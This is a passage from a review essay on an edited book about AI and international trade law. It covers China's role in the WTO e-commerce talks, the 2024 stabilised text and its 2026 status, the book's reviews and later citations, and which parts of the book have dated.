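Gao's chapter examines the same conflict over data in a trade negotiation. In 1998, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and to study electronic commerce, but they made little progress on new rules. In December 2017, a group of 71 members, including the United States, the EU and Japan, announced that they would explore negotiations of their own.

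China stayed out; it wanted to discuss mainly goods bought online, along with payment and delivery, and had reason to be wary of anything broader. In the dispute over foreign publications and films, WTO tribunals had ruled that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet. China had argued that online music was a different service, which barely existed when it made the promise.

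The group then met nine times in 2018, an unusually fast pace for the WTO. According to Gao, China realised that the talks were serious and that it could not shape the rules from outside, a lesson it had already learned when the United States blocked its attempt to join separate negotiations on services. China joined at the last minute, on 25 January 2019, when 76 members launched the negotiation on electronic commerce known as the Joint Statement Initiative.

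Gao analyses three submissions China made that year. Most of China's requests would help a company such as Alibaba sell goods abroad: simpler customs procedures, electronic signatures, and better access for payment and delivery services. China also asked members to "respect the Internet sovereignty" of others. Its draft articles included a broad exception for cybersecurity and preserved the right to review online content. On data flows, China said members needed more exploratory discussion, and that any flows should depend on security and comply with each member's own laws.

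The third submission would have stopped members from excluding one another's network equipment or cutting off the supply of components. It came after the United States had restricted sales to the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and other countries had kept the company out of their 5G networks. Gao expected the proposal to fail, partly because the security exception that China itself wanted would let other countries keep their bans.

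The hardest issues were free data flows, data localisation and the forced transfer of source code. Gao thinks a compromise was possible on the first two because people exaggerated the differences. American-style agreements protect only data transfers that serve a company's business, and they have public policy exceptions that China could use. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep in the country only the personal information and "important data" they collect there. This still covers a great deal of data, because official guidance treats any website with more than a million daily visitors as critical infrastructure.

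Gao proposes replacing local storage requirements with a right of access. The United States faced a similar problem with financial data, and kept finance out of the localisation ban in an earlier Pacific agreement because its regulators wanted to be sure of getting the data. The USMCA extended the ban to finance, provided that regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to data stored abroad. Gao believes China might accept the same arrangement, because it cares mainly about censorship and can block a foreign website wherever the data is stored.

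The analogy is weaker than it looks because American regulators wanted the data to supervise banks, whereas Chinese officials could want access to almost anything. Foreign governments might find that more alarming than local storage. Gao offers no comparable solution for source code.

His prediction that China could accept data clauses soon came true. In November 2020, China signed the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific trade agreement that protects data flows and prohibits localisation. But China gave up little control, because each government may decide for itself which exceptions it considers necessary, and the agreement's normal dispute procedure does not apply to these clauses.

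### An agreement without the data clauses

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for the provisions on data flows, localisation and source code, saying that it wanted to protect governments' right to regulate and to deal with anticompetitive behaviour. The negotiators published a "stabilised text" without these provisions on 26 July 2024.

The remaining text is mostly about making online trade easier and safer. Its 38 articles cover electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, consumer protection, spam and telecommunications. The parties promise not to charge one another customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content. Each must have some legal protection for personal data, but need not pass a comprehensive law like the GDPR. Article 25 also lets a party restrict transfers of personal data if its law provides a general way to make them with safeguards.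 This gives the EU much of the protection that Hervé says it seeks.

Gao (2024), in *The Joint Statement on E-commerce*, called the package "quite impressive" despite the missing clauses, because it showed that rival digital powers could still agree on something. He was most disappointed by the American withdrawal, which he considered largely a gesture to voters. He hoped the United States would return after the 2024 election, probably with demands for strong data-flow rules. But Kanth (2026), in *MC14*, reported that the United States stayed out when the other participants moved to put the agreement into effect.

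The participants wanted to add the agreement to the WTO's own rules, which requires every member's consent. Gao was right to see this as the other obstacle. He thought opposition from India and South Africa made consent highly unlikely, and the agreement was still blocked at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. According to the WTO's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026), 66 members accounting for about 70% of global trade adopted interim arrangements to bring it into force among themselves.

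The same conference let the worldwide ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions expire. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. The participants' promise not to charge these duties on one another's transmissions therefore matters more than it did in 2024, when the wider ban still applied.

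The agreement's legal status remains in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) described a long debate in July over whether a group of members, by then 67, could use the WTO's staff and director-general to run an agreement that the whole membership had not approved. The United States said the agreement was "not a WTO agreement", while China defended the arrangements. National approval is still under way. Switzerland, for example, opened a consultation in October 2026 that will run until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*).

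In 2021, Streinz thought the talks were unlikely to produce tangible results soon. It took almost three more years to agree on a text and longer still to find a way around the veto. The agreement leaves governments most of the freedom he wanted them to keep, although countries in the CPTPP or USMCA are still bound by the stricter clauses in those agreements. It also includes an article on open government data, a policy that Streinz thought would do little to reduce the largest companies' control over data.

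## Reviews, later use and what has dated

### Two reviews

The book received at least two reviews in law journals, one by Gabrielle Marceau and Federico Daniele (2022) in the *World Trade Review* and one by José-Miguel Bello Villarino (2023) in the *Asian Journal of International Law*. Bello Villarino, a research fellow at the University of Sydney, called the book "an excellent attempt" to fill a gap in the literature. He especially liked the editors' introduction and Shaffer's chapter, and thought the book would probably influence the field for years.

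Cambridge University Press publishes the book and both journals, and Marceau and the contributor Lim both worked at the WTO Secretariat. Neither connection shows bias, but Bello Villarino's praise would count for a little more if another publisher's journal had printed it.

Bello Villarino doubted that the book would easily find readers, because trade law and AI policy both take a long time to learn. He thought that a trade lawyer with some experience of digital trade would benefit from reading all of it, and that specialists in fields such as data protection or automated driving could use it to see how trade law affects their work.

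His main criticism was that the book offers policymakers few solutions. He made exceptions for Zufall and Zingg on data portability and for Gao on electronic commerce, though he found Gao's plan "perhaps too ambitious." Later events supported this doubt, as the negotiators dropped the data clauses to get an agreement.

The criticism is unfair if it means that the book makes few proposals. Lin wants an expert committee to inspect the ethical part of a car's software in confidence, Fukunaga would let companies and consumers take part in trade disputes, and Shaffer outlines a whole agreement. But few of these ideas are ready to use. Lin himself explains why his committee might not understand the code it received. Mercurio and Yu give practical advice, but to software developers rather than governments.

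The editors partly concede the point, writing that they "may have raised more questions than provided concrete answers." They also invite the criticism by saying that a core purpose of the book is to help policymakers and trade negotiators form their positions. A negotiator would find the contributors' disagreements at least as awkward as any shortage of proposals. For example, Peng wants clear and ambitious rules for classifying digital products, while Streinz warns that governments don't yet know enough about the value of data to write good rules on it.

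### Who has used it

The clearest sign of influence on policy is the WTO's *Trading with Intelligence* (2024), the Secretariat's first comprehensive report on AI and trade. It cites Lim's argument that governments should review their technical rules regularly, since new evidence may let them achieve the same goal with less harm to trade. It also cites Lin on how some AI systems are hard to explain even with full access to their code. The bibliography also lists Streinz's chapter.

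Several of the book's contributors helped with the report. Peng, Mishra and Ciuriak commented on the project at an early stage, and Peng also contributed an opinion piece. Marceau was among the WTO staff who commented on drafts. So the report is better evidence that trade officials were paying attention to the book's contributors than that the book persuaded readers who had no connection to it.

Peng's piece takes some of the book's questions further. WTO members that have opened a service sector must generally treat foreign suppliers no worse than "like" domestic ones. Peng asks whether an automated legal advice tool and a human lawyer are "like" suppliers. If they are, a government that has opened its market for legal advice might have to treat foreign software no worse than its own lawyers. She also proposes reviving the WTO's working group on competition, the kind of concrete proposal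 that Bello Villarino found lacking. She wants international rules against practices such as algorithmic price collusion and platforms favouring their own services in search results. She argues that such rules would leave competition authorities in poorer countries with less to do after the damage had happened.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (2023), McLaughlin cites the book as a sign that economic lawyers were paying more attention to AI, but calls the relationship between AI and investment treaties "uncharted territory." That slightly overstates the gap, because Streinz had already discussed investment claims over data, but the book does mostly omit the subject.

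McLaughlin argues that four kinds of government action on AI can become barriers to investment: limits on market access, restrictions on data, automated decisions by the state, and orders to reveal how an algorithm works. A foreign investor might challenge any of these before a tribunal, and McLaughlin finds the exceptions in existing treaties too narrow to cover the public concerns behind these measures. McLaughlin recommends rewriting the treaties to focus on protectionism and include human-centred principles for AI, and having tribunals hear more from technical experts and interested outsiders. These proposals for investment law are more developed than any in the book.

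The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore has put the editors' introduction on its website, apparently as course reading. Peng has since written her own book, *International Economic Law in the Era of Datafication*, which Meredith K. Lewis (2025) reviewed for the *Journal of World Investment & Trade*.

All these examples come from international economic law, so they support Bello Villarino's prediction that the book would influence its own field, but not his hope that specialists in other subjects would read it.

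### What AI can do

The introduction's account of AI has dated badly. The editors wrote that AI was "largely limited to discrete tasks" for which developers had trained it on large datasets, and that companies claiming it could do more were often selling "snake oil." They considered AI far from artificial general intelligence, by which they meant the ability to reason, generate knowledge and plan as broadly as people do.

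This reasonably described most products on sale at the time, but research had already begun to produce more general systems. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt many tasks for which it had no specific training. By 2024 the WTO was describing AI as adaptable to a wide range of domains and tasks. By late 2026, general-purpose models had clearly gone beyond discrete tasks and were doing long and varied work, including software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

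Most of the book's legal questions remain relevant after this change, and some have become more urgent. One is whether a promise to open a service sector covers AI, now that one model can draft contracts, translate and write software. Another is how to handle products that change after a regulator has approved them, which Ciuriak and Rodionova discussed for medical devices.

The introduction's main intellectual property example is whether an AI system can be an inventor. The spread of models trained on huge collections of text and images has since made it more pressing to ask whether developers may train them on copyrighted work without permission. According to the WTO, Japan changed its law in 2018 to allow this for any purpose, including commercial use. The EU allows commercial text and data mining unless the copyright owner objects. TRIPS permits such exceptions only in certain special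 cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. A country whose publishers lose money abroad could try to argue that an exception as broad as Japan's fails this test.

The editors' focus on data also looks less complete now, because access to computing power matters as well. A second edition would probably need a chapter on chips. The WTO cites a forecast that the market for AI chips will grow from $61.5 billion in 2023 to $621 billion in 2032. Such forecasts are unreliable, but the market is clearly growing. Trade law is already relevant, because the WTO's Information Technology Agreement removes tariffs on semiconductors and many other products.

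### From proposal to law

When the editors wrote, the EU's Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act and AI Act were still proposals, and the editors said it was unclear whether they would become law and in what form. The first two became law in 2022, and the AI Act followed in 2024. The AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems that pose greater risks, and the WTO calls it the first comprehensive legal framework on AI that applies across all sectors.

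The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market. A foreign developer shut out of that market might ask its government to complain to the WTO. The government would face the goods-or-services problem that Peng described for cars, because the act covers both AI inside physical products and AI that customers use online.

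The editors were right that governments would move from ethical principles to legislation, and the resulting laws differ a good deal. Johannes Fritz and colleagues, in a comparison cited by the WTO, examined eleven sets of AI rules from seven jurisdictions, including China, the EU and the United States. They found that governments had different priorities and often imposed different requirements even when they shared a priority. These differences make Weber's call for compatible rules more relevant, though they don't show that Shaffer was wrong to value variety.

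### The three missing topics

The editors say they could not cover developing countries, the environment or the taxation of AI. Later work has taken up all three, but unevenly.

Developing countries have received the most attention. The editors feared that these countries would use AI and follow rules that were both designed elsewhere. Bello Villarino praised the book for being more than a collection of regional experiences, but that consistency is probably why no chapter is about what a poorer country needs from trade law.

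The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* is largely about whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. In its simulations, AI raises incomes in high-income economies by 14% by 2040, but by only 8% in lower-income economies if they fail to catch up technologically. If those economies halve the gap in digital infrastructure and adopt AI more widely, their gain rises to 15%. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they do not address who will write the rules. The WTO's earlier report is more discouraging on that question, since it found that Uganda was the only least-developed country to have adopted AI policies.

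Trade law does promise help, since TRIPS requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries. But the WTO reports that governments have applied this requirement unevenly, and cites a 2024 book by Mishra that criticizes technology transfer clauses for requiring only best efforts and providing no clear mechanism. Developed countries reply that private companies own most of the technology, so governments cannot simply transfer it. Both points seem right, which suggests that the existing clauses will do little to transfer AI technology.

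Peng and colleagues raised environmental concerns about the mining of rare earths for AI hardware and the emissions from data centres, and asked how trade law should account for the climate impact of services that depend on data. The WTO notes that AI uses a lot of energy, that countries with plentiful renewable power may gain an advantage, and that environmental protection is among the AI Act's aims. This background is useful but does not answer the editors' legal question. It is much harder for a government to tell which power station supplied the electricity for a foreign chatbot's answer than to inspect an imported machine.

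Tax negotiations have progressed further, though mostly outside trade law. The editors described repeated failures to agree on how to tax digital companies that have no local office, and American threats against countries that taxed them unilaterally. On 8 October 2021, a week after the book appeared online, 136 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a plan that included a minimum corporate tax and a new right to tax the largest companies where their customers are. The new taxing right then stalled.

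Customs duties raise a related problem that the introduction does not mention. A government charging a percentage tariff on an imported robot must decide how much of the robot's value comes from its software. The WTO explains that customs officials can add licence fees to the price if the fees relate to the goods and the buyer has to pay them as a condition of the sale. They can also add the cost of design work that the buyer supplied, if it was done outside the importing country. These rules are harder to apply when the maker will keep improving the robot's software for years after it is imported.
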